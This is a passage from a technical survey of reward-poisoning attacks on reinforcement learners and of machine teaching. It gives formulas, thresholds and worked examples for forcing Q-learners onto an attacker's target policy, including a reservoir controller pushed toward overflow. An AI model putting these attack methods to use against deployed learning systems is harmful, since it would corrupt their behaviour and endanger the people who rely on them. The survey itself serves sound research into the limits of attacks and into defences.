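This argument requires stronger assumptions than low regret in the distant future. By the end of its T steps, each learner must find a policy whose score is within α of the best, with failure probability at most β (here an error probability, not an exploration rate). The theorem requires α to be below μ_min/(2√2) and β to be below 1/(8|S||A|), where μ_min is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. In the two-state example, with long episodes and equally likely starting states, μ_min is 0.05, so each learner must get within about 0.018 of the best score at least 97% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know α or β, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the learners are less accurate than this.

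The coin flips could also serve a harmless purpose for a designer who wants data on an environment before deciding on a task, by making an ordinary no-regret learner explore every state and action.

**Attack.** The true rewards and observed transitions give the attacker a set of plausible environments, which shrinks as the data accumulate. The attacker chooses cuts large enough to work in all of them:

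$$\widehat\Delta(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ Q_{\mathrm{high}}(s,a)-V_{\mathrm{low}}(s)+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\mathrm{low}}(s)}\right\}$$

Q_high is the highest plausible Q-value of the rival action, V_low is the lowest plausible value of the state under the target policy, and μ_low is the smallest plausible share of time that the neighbour spends in that state. The attacker computes them with a version of the Bellman equation that uses the best or worst plausible reward and transition at each step. As before, it does not change the target policy's rewards.

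Suppose the attacker in the two-state example knows the transitions exactly but each reward only to within 0.1. The value of always moving could then be anywhere from −1 to 1, because an error of 0.1 at every step adds up to 1 over the discounted future. Staying once could have a Q-value of up to 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. The cut must therefore be 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, twice the cut needed with full knowledge. If the attacker knew each reward to within 0.01, the cut would be 2.2, but reducing the uncertainty tenfold takes about a hundred times as many observations.

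The attacker stops exploring when it can guarantee that no cut exceeds the ideal one by more than a chosen amount, m. A smaller m leads to smaller cuts in the later attack but uses up more learners during exploration.

### What ignorance costs

U2's average cost includes the change in reward at each step and a penalty λ whenever the learner deviates from the target policy. Over L learners with T steps each, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4p, it is no greater than

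$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,C_{\mathrm{explore}}+\big(\lVert\Delta^*\rVert_\infty+\lambda+m\big)\frac{\mathrm{SubOpt}(T)}{T}$$

Here k₀ bounds the number of learners used for exploration, and C_explore bounds the cost per step during that phase. SubOpt(T) bounds the number of steps on which a learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. The second term differs from the bound for an attacker with full knowledge only by m. The first term goes to zero as the number of learners L grows, because k₀ grows only logarithmically with L. In the long run, not knowing the environment adds very little to the average cost.

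The attacker may have to wait an extremely long time before starting. Suppose the attacker in the two-state example expects 1,000 learners, allows for reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, and chooses m = 0.2 and p = 0.05. U2's stopping rule then requires at least 360 million observations of every state-action pair, or more than 1.4 billion steps in total. Much of that number comes from a cautious bound on how errors accumulate over future steps, which multiplies them by 1/(1 − γ)² = 100. A less cautious attacker could start sooner but would lose the guarantee. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how much sooner would be practical.

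U2 also requires extensive access, because the attacker replaces every reward during exploration. The attacker doesn't steer the learners towards the target in this phase, so an attacker facing only one learner would have no later learners to steer. A seller who can add some fake reviews has far less control over a platform's feedback than U2 requires.

An attacker who already has records of other learners behaving naturally can skip the coin flips and start with the attack phase. The size of the cuts then depends on how well the records cover each action. Some actions may be poorly covered, because competent learners soon stop taking actions that give low rewards. The guarantee depends on the state-action pair with the fewest observations, so the attacker could make much larger cuts than necessary even with a very large set of records.

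## How much faster is an attack that watches the learner's internal state?

Rakhsha and colleagues' online attack on rewards is fixed, meaning the attacker makes the same change to the reward each time the learner takes a given action in a given state. An adaptive attack also depends on what the learner has learned so far, so the attacker might cut that reward heavily one time and leave it alone the next.

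*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) analyses an early fixed attack on Q-learning, in which the attacker falsifies the costs the learner receives. Because the false costs are consistent, the learner's Q-values converge as if those costs were real. The paper gives the exact linear inequalities that the false costs must satisfy to install a target policy. Zhang and colleagues study what an attacker gains by reading the learner's Q-table and adapting each alteration to what it contains.

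Their learner has a constant exploration rate ε and updates one entry of its Q-table after each step:

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\delta+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\big)$$

The learning rate α sets how far the new information replaces the old entry, and δ is the attacker's change, which can't exceed Δ in either direction. The target policy may specify actions in only some states, called the target states. The attack cost is the expected number of steps on which the target policy's actions don't yet have the highest values in the table. An attack is feasible if that number stays finite however long the learner runs.

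An attacker who knows the starting Q-table and the learning rates can track the learner's Q-values without breaking into the learner. Each update follows from the state, the action, the altered reward and the next state, so the attacker can keep an identical table.

### The band around the true Q-values

An adaptive attack may keep the Q-values from converging, so the usual convergence proofs don't apply. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the learner with two imaginary learners that start with the same Q-table and go through the same states and actions. One always receives Δ more than the true reward, and the other Δ less.

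The real learner's entries can never rise above those of the first imaginary learner. If they are no higher before an update, they are no higher after it, because both the reward and the best next Q-value in the formula are no higher. By the same argument, they never fall below those of the second. The imaginary learners receive consistent rewards, so their Q-values do converge. An extra Δ at every step adds Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ) to every Q-value, so in the long run

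$$\big|\,Q_t(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\,\big|\ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

apart from an error that shrinks to zero. The learner must keep trying every action in every state, and its learning rate must fall towards zero, but not too quickly.

In the two-state example, staying has a true Q-value of 10 and moving has 9. With a cap of 0.04, the band extends 0.4 either way, so the learner's value for staying ends up between 9.6 and 10.4 and its value for moving between 8.6 and 9.4. These ranges don't overlap, so the learner eventually stays whatever the attacker does. The ranges first touch when the cap reaches 0.05.

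In general, there are two caps below which attacks fail:

$$\Delta_1=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-\max_{a\neq\pi^*(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Big],\qquad
\Delta_2=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\Big]$$

π* is the optimal policy under the true rewards. With a cap below Δ₁, the learner learns π* in every state. With a cap below Δ₂, the attacker can't make the learner adopt the target action in the state where that action is furthest behind, though the learner may still deviate from π* in other states. Both Δ₁ and Δ₂ are 0.05 in the two-state example, because the gap is 1 in each state. If the gap in B were 3, Δ₁ would still be 0.05 but Δ₂ would be 0.15.

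Huang and Zhu had already derived a limit for fixed attacks that also comes to 0.05 here. The band argument shows that an attacker who watches the Q-table can't get below that limit either.

### A cap that is large enough

To show that some attacks succeed, Zhang and colleagues adapt the map between rewards and Q-values that Ma and colleagues used for stored data. They raise the Q-value of each target action by Δ/(1 + γ), lower its rivals' by the same amount, and compute the rewards that produce the new table. No reward changes by more than Δ, and the target action comes out ahead in every target state if Δ exceeds

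$$\Delta_3=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_{s}\Big[\max_{a\neq\pi_\dagger(s)}Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\Big]_+$$

where the maximum covers the target states and [x]₊ is x or 0, whichever is larger. This gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 in the two-state example. The target's smallest lead is 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), an expression that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues connect to their own test of whether an environment is attackable.

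The guarantees therefore don't cover caps between 0.05 and 0.95. For fixed attacks on this example, the exact limit is 0.5, as it was for an attack on a planner's rewards. Adding the margins in the two states again shows that the altered rewards for moving must total more than those for staying. The original rewards for staying total 2 more, and changing each of the four rewards can close that gap by at most Δ, so Δ must exceed 0.5. A cap of 0.51 is enough, because the attacker can then raise each reward for moving to 0.51 and lower each reward for staying to 0.49.

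The lower bound is loose because the band limits each Q-value separately. To raise the Q-value of moving by the full Δ/(1 − γ), the attacker also has to add Δ to all later rewards, which raises the Q-value of staying. The upper bound is loose because the construction keeps the Q-values close to their original levels. At a cap of 0.95, it raises the reward for moving by 0.95 and cuts the reward for staying by only 0.05, leaving every Q-value at 9.5. The attack at a cap of 0.5 splits the change evenly between the two rewards, and the Q-values fall to about 5.

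Watching the learner may save the attacker time, but in this example the alteration size Δ must still be at least 0.5. Once the learner always moves, apart from exploration, it receives at most Δ per move, so in the long run neither state's value can exceed 10Δ. Staying for one step still gives at least 1 − Δ. For moving to remain better in both states, the lower of the two values, V, must be at least 1 − Δ + 0.9V, and therefore at least 10(1 − Δ). V can be at least 10(1 − Δ) and at most 10Δ only if Δ is at least 0.5.

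The lower bound is just as loose in Huang and Zhu's case study, a hydroelectric reservoir whose controller learns when to open a valve. The attacker wants the valve shut when the reservoir is full, which would cause an overflow. With a discount factor of 0.8, Huang and Zhu calculate that the attacker must change some cost by at least 3.53, but a fixed attack actually needs a change five times as large. Keeping the valve shut when the reservoir is full costs 30 per step, or a discounted total of 150, while the best policy has a total cost of −26.6 (a gain). Changing every cost by at most Δ narrows the difference between two policies by at most 2Δ per step, or 10Δ in discounted total, so the attacker must change some cost by at least 17.66.

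### One push at a time

At every step, Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack checks the learner's value table and changes the reward only if the table isn't already right. If the learner has just taken an action the attacker wants, the attack adds just enough reward to rank that action above the others. If the learner has taken an unwanted action, the attack subtracts enough to rank it below a wanted one.

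Suppose the learner in the two-state example has learned the true Q-values, has a learning rate of 0.9 and, for now, doesn't explore. The attacker wants its chosen actions to lead by 0.1 in Q-value.

The learner stays in A. Without interference, the entry for staying would remain at 10. The attacker needs it to fall to 8.9, just below the 9 for moving, so it subtracts 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22 from the reward. The learner then moves to B, where it stays once, and the attacker subtracts the same amount from the reward. After three steps and two altered rewards, the entry for moving is higher than the entry for staying in both states.

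The attacker has to divide by the learning rate because each update corrects only that fraction of the learner's prediction error. At a rate of 0.1, each cut would have to be 11. The routine therefore works best on a learner with a high learning rate. If the rate falls over time, as the band argument requires, an attacker who starts late needs a much higher cap than one who starts early.

The attack is quick, but the total change it makes to the rewards keeps growing. A move earns no reward of its own, so the entry for moving would fall below 8.9 if the attacker stopped interfering. To hold it at 9, the attacker has to add about 0.9 to the reward for every move. A non-target-only attack would avoid these additions, but Zhang and colleagues' attack cost doesn't reflect that difference.

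### Luring the learner from state to state

The routine can teach an action only in states that the learner visits. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five states. The goal is at the right-hand end and gives a reward of 1, each move subtracts 0.1, and episodes start next to the goal. The target policy goes right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it goes left into the wall. A learner that follows this policy almost never reaches the leftmost state, so the attacker has few chances to teach the action there.

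The Fast Adaptive Attack solves this by teaching a temporary policy first:

1. The attacker ranks the target states by how many steps the learner would need to reach them from the start, with the furthest first.
2. For the first state on the list, the attacker works out the quickest route and uses the routine to teach the learner to follow it.
3. When the learner arrives, the attacker teaches it the target action there.
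4. The attacker then lures the learner to the next state on the list. The new route must respect every target action already taught, so the earlier work survives.
5. Once the table is right in all target states, the attacker uses the routine only to keep it that way.

On the chain, the attacker first teaches the learner to go left all the way to the wall. It then reverses the direction in the remaining states, from left to right. The order matters because if the attacker first taught the learner to go right in the second state from the left, the learner could get past that state to the wall only by a random action.

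Leftover directions in states that the target policy doesn't cover are harmless to the attacker, because the attacker has no preference about what the learner does there.

### Polynomial and exponential time

Let k be the number of target states, H the maximum length of an episode, and D_ε the travel time between the two states furthest apart when the learner takes the quickest route but still explores. If the cap is large enough never to restrict the attacker, the expected cost is at most

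$$k\,\frac{|S||A|H}{1-\varepsilon}+\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{k}D_\varepsilon$$

The first term covers episodes in which the learner is still learning the directions. Teaching an action in one state takes at most |A|/(1 − ε) visits on average. The second term covers travel to the next state. Each target action already taught may block the best route, and the learner then has to explore to get past it, which can lengthen the journey by a factor of |A|/ε.

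That factor applies once per target state, so the bound grows exponentially with k. It is polynomial in the size of a grid world only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. A target policy that specifies an action in every state doesn't meet this condition. The second term alone exceeds 350,000 steps for the chain with two actions, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a target action in each of its four non-goal states. The attack is far faster than this in simulation, partly because the proof covers any ranking of the states, including bad ones.

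For the fixed attack, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how long the learner takes to try every action in every state, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. On the chain, a learner that prefers to go right takes a random action on 10% of steps, and half of those go left. It needs 20 steps on average to get one state to the left of the start, 420 to get two, and 8,040 to reach the wall. Each extra state multiplies the time by about 19, so a chain of 12 states would take around 7 trillion steps.

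This upper bound and example do not prove that every fixed attack is slow. One that exploits the period before the learner's preferences settle might be faster. The long wait also depends on how the learner explores. A learner such as UCRL, which seeks out actions it is uncertain about, should reach the wall much sooner, so a fixed attack on it need not take exponential time.

### Results on the chain

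The thresholds for the five-state chain are much lower than those in the two-state example. Walking into the wall wastes only one step, so its Q-value is 0.139 below that of going right. This gives Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0.0069 and Δ₃ = 0.132. Zhang and colleagues found by simulation that the Fast Adaptive Attack is unrestricted only when the cap is about 1 or higher.

Each attack was run 1,000 times, for 100,000 steps each time. The fixed attack, with a cap of 0.2, left the learner off target for about 9,430 steps on average, roughly comparable to the 8,040-step wait to reach the wall. The Fast Adaptive Attack took 30.4 steps, about 300 times fewer, but its cap was 1, which is five times higher and equal to the largest reward in the environment.

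Some of the advantage therefore comes from the higher cap, but other simulations suggest that most of it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues used an optimiser to look for better attacks of both kinds at caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Raising the cap helped the fixed attacks only slightly. The best adaptive attack took 13 steps at a cap of 1, but at a cap of 0.1, which allows only small alterations, it was no better than a fixed one.

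Another test capped every attack at 2 and used chains of 3 to 12 states. The time needed by the best fixed attack appeared to grow exponentially with chain length, while the time needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly, which is better than the theoretical guarantee.

All these learners had a constant learning rate of 0.9, which violates the step-size conditions behind Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃. A rate this high also helps an adaptive attacker, because a single altered reward almost overwrites an entry in the table. The experiments don't show how much of the advantage would remain at a lower rate.

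### Training the attacker by reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues designed the Fast Adaptive Attack to make their proof work, so faster adaptive attacks may exist. To find them, they treat the attacker's problem as an MDP. The attacker's state consists of the learner's state, action, next state, true reward and entire Q-table. The attacker's action is the alteration δ. The environment and the learner's update rule determine the transitions.

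Counting the steps on which the table is wrong gives the attacker little guidance, because the count doesn't distinguish a table that is nearly right from one that is hopeless. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a graded penalty:

$$\sum_{s\ \text{in target states}}\Big[\max_{a\neq\pi_\dagger(s)}Q_t(s,a)-Q_t(s,\pi_\dagger(s))+\eta\Big]_+$$

In the two-state example with a margin η of 0.1, the penalty starts at 2.2 because each state contributes 10 − 9 + 0.1 = 1.1. It falls to 1.1 after the first cut and to 0 after the second.

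Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Starting from scratch, the attacker never taught all the target actions in any of four tests, which used chains of 6 and 12 states and two target policies on a 10 × 10 grid. They suspect that the attacker explored too little, as a learner does on the long chain. Its random variations in δ rarely brought the learner to the more remote target states, so the attacker learned to teach only the actions in states that the learner often visited.

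Training worked when the attacker started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned only a correction to add to each of its alterations. How much the correction helped depended on which of the two grid policies was the target. Under both policies, the target actions lead the learner from one target state to the next, so the quickest approach is to bring it to the beginning of this path. The Fast Adaptive Attack always first targets the state furthest from the learner's starting point, in the top-left corner. The first policy's path begins in that corner, and training added little. The corner is in the middle of the second policy's path, and there training cut the attack from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

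Those 500 steps don't include the attacker's own training. Each training run lasted 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 5 million steps, against a copy of the learner in a copy of the environment. An attacker without an accurate simulator of both couldn't train this way.

Later work also trains attackers by reinforcement learning, including against neural-network learners. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) defines an adaptive attacker more loosely, as one that takes the victim's past interactions into account. This attacker doesn't need to read a Q-table, but it has an easier goal, because it only tries to lower the victim's reward rather than impose a particular policy.

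## How few steps does a teacher need?

The Fast Adaptive Attack teaches a policy in few steps, but there may be faster ways. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows a learner's algorithm can get the result they want from it with the least training data.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that must find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold are labeled negative and the rest positive. The learner needs about 1,000 randomly chosen examples to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If it can choose which numbers to ask about, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples for any level of accuracy, a negative one just below the threshold and a positive one just above it. For an accuracy of 0.001, the two must be at most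 0.001 apart.

A target's teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that singles it out. If a classifier's threshold must be a multiple of 0.001, a negative label at 0.299 and a positive one at 0.300 leave 0.3 as the only possibility, so the teaching dimension of 0.3 is 2.

The best lesson depends on the learner's algorithm. Suppose a learner fits lines through the origin, and a teacher wants it to learn y = x. The single point (1, 1) is enough for ordinary least squares. Ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero, would learn a slope of 0.5 from the same point if its shrinkage weight were 1. The teacher would have to supply (1, 2) instead, which isn't on the line, so even a well-meaning teacher may need to falsify data.

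### When the teacher can't choose the state

In classification, the teacher can present any example at any time. A reinforcement learner usually generates its own examples by acting, so the teacher may have to wait for it to reach a particular state before correcting its behaviour there. In the two-state example, a teacher who could change only rewards needed three steps, because the learner had to travel from A to B between the two corrections. A teacher who could put the learner into B would need only two steps.

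*The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) calculates how the number of steps depends on the teacher's control. The learner takes its top-ranked action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The teacher knows the update rule and sees the Q-table. Teaching and learning both stop as soon as each state's target action ranks first. The teaching dimension for this learner is the expected number of steps the best teacher needs in the worst case over all target policies, starting Q-tables and environments of a given size.

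| Level | What the teacher can choose | Steps in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State, action, reward and next state | $\lvert S\rvert$ |
| 2 | State, reward and next state | $\lvert S\rvert(\lvert A\rvert-1)$ |
| 3 | Reward, and any starting or next state that the environment could produce | about $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert H\left(\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{D}$ |
| 4 | Reward only | about $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert H\left(\frac{1}{p_{\min}(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^{D}$ |

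H is the length of an episode, D is the number of moves needed to reach the most remote state, and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The last two rows leave out constant factors.

A teacher who controls everything needs one step per state. The teacher puts the learner in each state, replaces its action with the target action, and gives a reward large enough to rank that action first.

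If the learner chooses its own actions, one visit to a state may not be enough to teach the target action. Suppose a state has three actions and the target action ranks last. A learner that doesn't explore takes the top action, and the teacher punishes that action enough to rank it last. On the next visit the teacher does the same to the other rival, which leaves the target action on top. In general, this takes |A| − 1 visits. Exploration doesn't change the expected number when the target action starts in last place, because two effects cancel exactly. The learner sometimes tries the target action by chance, and a large reward then moves it to the top immediately, but the learner also sometimes repeats an action that the teacher has already punished, which makes no progress.

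### A chain of three states

The number of steps rises steeply at levels 3 and 4 because the learner must make an unbroken series of moves to reach a remote state. An example is a chain of three states, Start, Middle and End, in each of which the learner can go forward or quit. Quitting leads to a dead end, where the learner waits until the 20-step episode ends and then returns to Start. From Start and Middle, going forward reaches the next state half the time and the dead end otherwise. From End, both actions lead to the dead end. The learner initially prefers to quit in every state, and the target policy is to go forward in all three. The exploration rate is 0.1.

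With two actions, one visit to each state is enough. A teacher who can place the learner anywhere therefore needs three steps.

At level 3, the teacher can't place the learner in Middle, but it can make a forward move succeed because success is a possible outcome. The first episode begins in Start, where the teacher teaches the learner to go forward. In later episodes the learner reaches Middle unless it explores, so a visit takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 episodes on average. Reaching End requires two forward moves in a row, which takes 1/0.9² ≈ 1.23 episodes on average. The total is about 3.35 episodes, or 67 steps, if we count the rest of an episode as wasted after a lesson, as Zhang and colleagues do.

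At level 4, the teacher has to leave the forward moves to chance, so each one succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The same calculation gives 1 + 1/0.45 + 1/0.45² ≈ 8.16 episodes, or 163 steps.

The difference is much larger on a longer chain. If End were ten moves away and the learner already preferred to go forward, a single visit would take about 57 steps at level 3 and nearly 59,000 at level 4.

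The wasted steps don't undo earlier lessons, because the teacher can always choose a reward that leaves the Q-table unchanged.

NavTeach, the general method, teaches temporary routes to remote states, as the Fast Adaptive Attack does. It finds a shortest route from the start to every state, arranges the routes in a tree and finishes the outer branches before the states that lead to them. Later routes therefore never pass through a finished state, and the teacher needs to teach each link in the tree only once. This gives the upper bounds in the table. The lower bounds come from environments like the chain but with many end states, each of which needs |A| − 1 separate trips. At level 3, with 100 states and D = 10, the bounds differ by a factor of about 2.2, so no method can be much faster than NavTeach in the worst case.

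Finding the shortest lesson for a particular environment is harder than bounding the worst case. At level 3 it is NP-hard because the teacher must find the shortest route through every state that requires a lesson, which is a version of the travelling salesman problem.

### What makes a learner easy to teach

Exploration interrupts a learner that is being taught on its way to remote states, although it usually helps a learner that has no teacher. Without exploration (ε = 0), the number of steps needed at level 3 falls to about |S||A|H. At level 4, the number can still grow exponentially with D, because random transitions also interrupt the learner.

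Zhang and colleagues compare these counts with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without a teacher, some versions of Q-learning can find a policy within δ of the best score in about H³|S||A|/δ² steps. If the learner can reach every state reasonably often, a teacher needs only about H|S||A| steps, and can even teach a Q-learner that never explores and might not find the best policy by itself. The goals differ, though, because an ordinary learner can ignore a state that it almost never visits, where its action hardly affects its score. The teacher must still teach the target action in that state, and this requirement accounts for most of the exponential number of steps.

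The counts also assume that a single reward can be extreme enough to move an action to the top or bottom of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case where rewards must stay between 0 and 1, which would require more steps. They extend the results to SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates one step later and may need twice as many visits to a state. They also leave open whether similar results hold for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly.

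### Teaching by demonstration

If the teacher can also demonstrate the right action in any state, |S| one-step demonstrations are enough, as at level 1. The learner doesn't have to try the wrong actions first. A teacher whose available actions differ from the learner's, such as a dog trainer, can't always give these demonstrations.

Much of the work on demonstrations concerns learners that infer rewards by inverse reinforcement learning and then compute a policy for them. A few demonstrations can therefore teach behaviour in states that the teacher never showed. The teacher chooses demonstrations to rule out reward functions that would lead to a different policy.

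Cakmak and Lopes (2012) designed an early method of this kind in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*. If rewards are a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of a cell in a grid, each demonstrated action gives linear inequalities that the weights must satisfy. Their method repeatedly picks the demonstration that removes the largest volume of possible weights. They also used it to write instructions for people who teach machines, and these proved useful in a user study.

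A small volume doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) points out that if a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the inequalities become an equation. The remaining weights then form a flat slice with no volume, so the method stops even if many of them would produce the wrong policy.

Brown and Niekum instead look for the fewest demonstrations that establish every inequality needed to make the target policy optimal. This is a set cover problem, in which each demonstration covers some of the inequalities. Their algorithm, SCOT, repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most inequalities still uncovered, so it may use more than the minimum. On 20 random grids with 81 cells each, it chose an average of 17.2 state-action pairs in about a second, and the learner then took a wrong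 action in 0.7% of states. The volume method, at its most precise setting, took almost three hours and chose an average of only 8.5 pairs, which left the learner taking a wrong action in 18.6% of states.

In both methods, the teacher chooses all the demonstrations in advance. In Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues' *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the teacher picks each demonstration based on the learner's progress. A teacher who knows the learner's update rule chooses the demonstration that brings the learner's reward weights closest to a set of target weights. The number of demonstrations then grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so each tenfold reduction in error adds roughly the same number. This guarantee requires that the demonstrations push the weights in nearly the right direction and that the learner's reward function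 can represent the teacher's preferences.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also tested a teacher who didn't know the update rule. This teacher periodically evaluated the learner, then demonstrated the task where the learner's expected reward differed most from the teacher's own. In a driving simulator, the learner improved much faster than with random demonstrations. The method failed when the teacher wanted the learner to use the car-pool lane except when police were present. The learner's reward function was a weighted sum of the available features, which couldn't represent that exception. The teacher kept demonstrating the lane with police, where the learner made no progress, and the learner performed worse overall than with random demonstrations. Giving the learner a more flexible reward function solved the problem.

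A learner that infers the right rewards in one environment may still behave wrongly in another. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several reward functions possible. They extend SCOT to choose informative environments first and then feedback within them. In their example with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between pairs of behaviours narrowed them most. For the same amount of feedback, their method led to better performance in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly.

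### Teaching and attacking as one problem

Zhu and colleagues call data poisoning "a special case of machine teaching", while Zhang and colleagues say more cautiously that the two are "mathematically similar". Both problems have the form

$$\min_{D}\ \mathrm{Cost}(D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Learner}(D)\ \text{being an acceptable result}$$

where D is the training data. The constraint is the same for a teacher and an attacker with equal access who want the same policy. If the cost can be any function of the data, then poisoning is indeed a special case. But a teaching dimension counts the items in D, whereas a poisoning attack usually measures the distance between D and the clean data. The best solution for one measure can be poor for the other.

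In the two-state example, suppose the learner is in A, has the true Q-values, doesn't explore and has a learning rate of 0.1. As in the Fast Adaptive Attack, the teacher wants to lower the Q-value of staying from 10 to 8.9 by changing rewards. The fastest way is to subtract 11 from one reward. The teacher could instead subtract about 1.15 from the reward on each of ten consecutive steps. This takes ten times as long but makes the largest alteration almost ten times smaller. The total alteration rises slightly, from 11 to 11.5, so which lesson is better depends on which of the two usual measures of size is used.

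Both teachers and attackers may want to minimise the learning time or the total change to the rewards. The Fast Adaptive Attack minimises time, while a well-meaning principal may have a limited budget for incentives. Zhu and colleagues describe optimal reward shaping as minimising both the time and the change.

An attacker who can change only rewards needs the same minimum number of steps in the worst case as a level 4 teacher. A cap on the alterations can raise that minimum but not lower it. The attacker can avoid many of these steps by leaving remote states out of the target policy. Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude from their own result that a learner that needs so few well-chosen demonstrations is probably easy to poison.

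The equivalence also depends on whether the teacher may falsify data. The demonstrations in these studies are genuine examples of the policy the teacher wants. An attacker could mix in false ones, and so has more demonstrations to choose from. In Q-learning, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues let the teacher invent any reward, even when the target policy is optimal under the true rewards.

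## When can no affordable attack install the target policy?

An attacker who can report any reward can teach any policy in an environment with finitely many states and actions. But a learner that expects rewards between 0 and 1 might reject a reward of −1. A learner that generalises from one action to another might also infer a rival action's reward from rewards the attacker left unchanged. Either obstacle can make a target policy unaffordable, which here means the total alteration grows in proportion to how long the learner runs.

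### Rewards that must stay in range

In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) study a learner that plays T episodes of H steps each. An attacker between the learner and the environment can change the reward, replace the learner's action before it takes effect, or do both. The attack cost is the total change in reward plus the number of replaced actions. All rewards, including altered ones, lie between 0 and 1. The attacker may interfere only when the learner departs from the target policy, as in a non-target-only attack.

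Their counterexample also has two states, A and B, and a choice between staying and moving, but here the target policy always stays. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and moving gives 1 from either state. Episodes last two steps, and rewards are not discounted.

A learner that starts in A and follows the target policy gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. It could instead move to B and stay there. The attacker can cut the reward for the move from 1 to 0 but no further, and can't change the 0.6 for staying in B, because staying is the target action. The rival policy therefore earns at least 0.6, and the learner prefers it.

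Replacing actions doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can at best make the target policy tie with the rival. If the attacker turns the move into a stay, the learner remains in A and gets 0.25 twice, as it would under the target policy. If the attacker lets the move go ahead, the rival earns 1.6.

This impossibility depends on where episodes start. If they all start in A, a learner that follows the target policy never reaches B. An attacker could then lower the reward for staying in B to 0.2 and both rewards for moving to 0. Staying would be the best action in both states, and the attacker would alter rewards only when the learner departed from the target policy. Rangi and colleagues' rule forbids this because it bars changes to the rewards for the target's actions, even in states that the target policy never visits. If some episodes start in B, the same attack changes the reward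 by 0.4 at every step of those episodes, which exceeds the attacker's budget.

### Changing rewards and actions together

An attacker who can do both can replace each deviating action with the target action and report a reward of 0. Deviating then has no effect on the next state and only loses the reward that the target action would have earned. In the counterexample, a learner that tries to leave A stays there and gets a reward of 0 for that step. Trying to leave and then staying now earns 0.25, compared with 0.5 for staying twice.

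The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or transitions. If μ_min is the smallest average reward for any target action, each deviation costs the learner at least μ_min, so

$$\text{number of deviations}\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Regret}(T)}{\mu_{\min}}$$

If the learner's regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so does the attack cost.

Rangi and colleagues argue that no attack can guarantee success against every competent learner if its total tampering, C, grows more slowly than √T. They point to BARBAR-RL, an algorithm designed to withstand tampering, whose regret is of order √T + C². If C grew that slowly, C² would grow more slowly than T, so the learner's average shortfall under the true rewards would go to zero and it couldn't be following a worse policy most of the time. Less robust learners may require less tampering.

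The method requires every target action to have a positive average reward. Rangi and colleagues exclude zero rewards to avoid what they call a minor technicality about ties, but the attack fails with zero rewards in the report's usual two-state example. Moving gives a reward of 0 there, so a learner that always moves earns nothing, and no other policy can earn less unless some rewards fall below 0. The attacker could keep rewards in range by swapping the rewards for moving and staying, but would then have to add 1 to the reward for every move.

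Attacks that only replace the learner's actions can install some target policies. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents one with a guarantee that holds only for target policies satisfying a certain assumption. For other targets, the attack may fail, or the number of actions it replaces may grow linearly with the length of training.

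If rewards can take any value, changing them is enough. Rangi and colleagues designed an attack of this kind for someone who doesn't know the environment. It works on a single learner, unlike U2, which uses up many learners while exploring. The attacker keeps running estimates of the average rewards but doesn't estimate the transitions. When the learner deviates at step h, the attacker reports

$$r_{\mathrm{target}}-\epsilon-(H-h)\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$$

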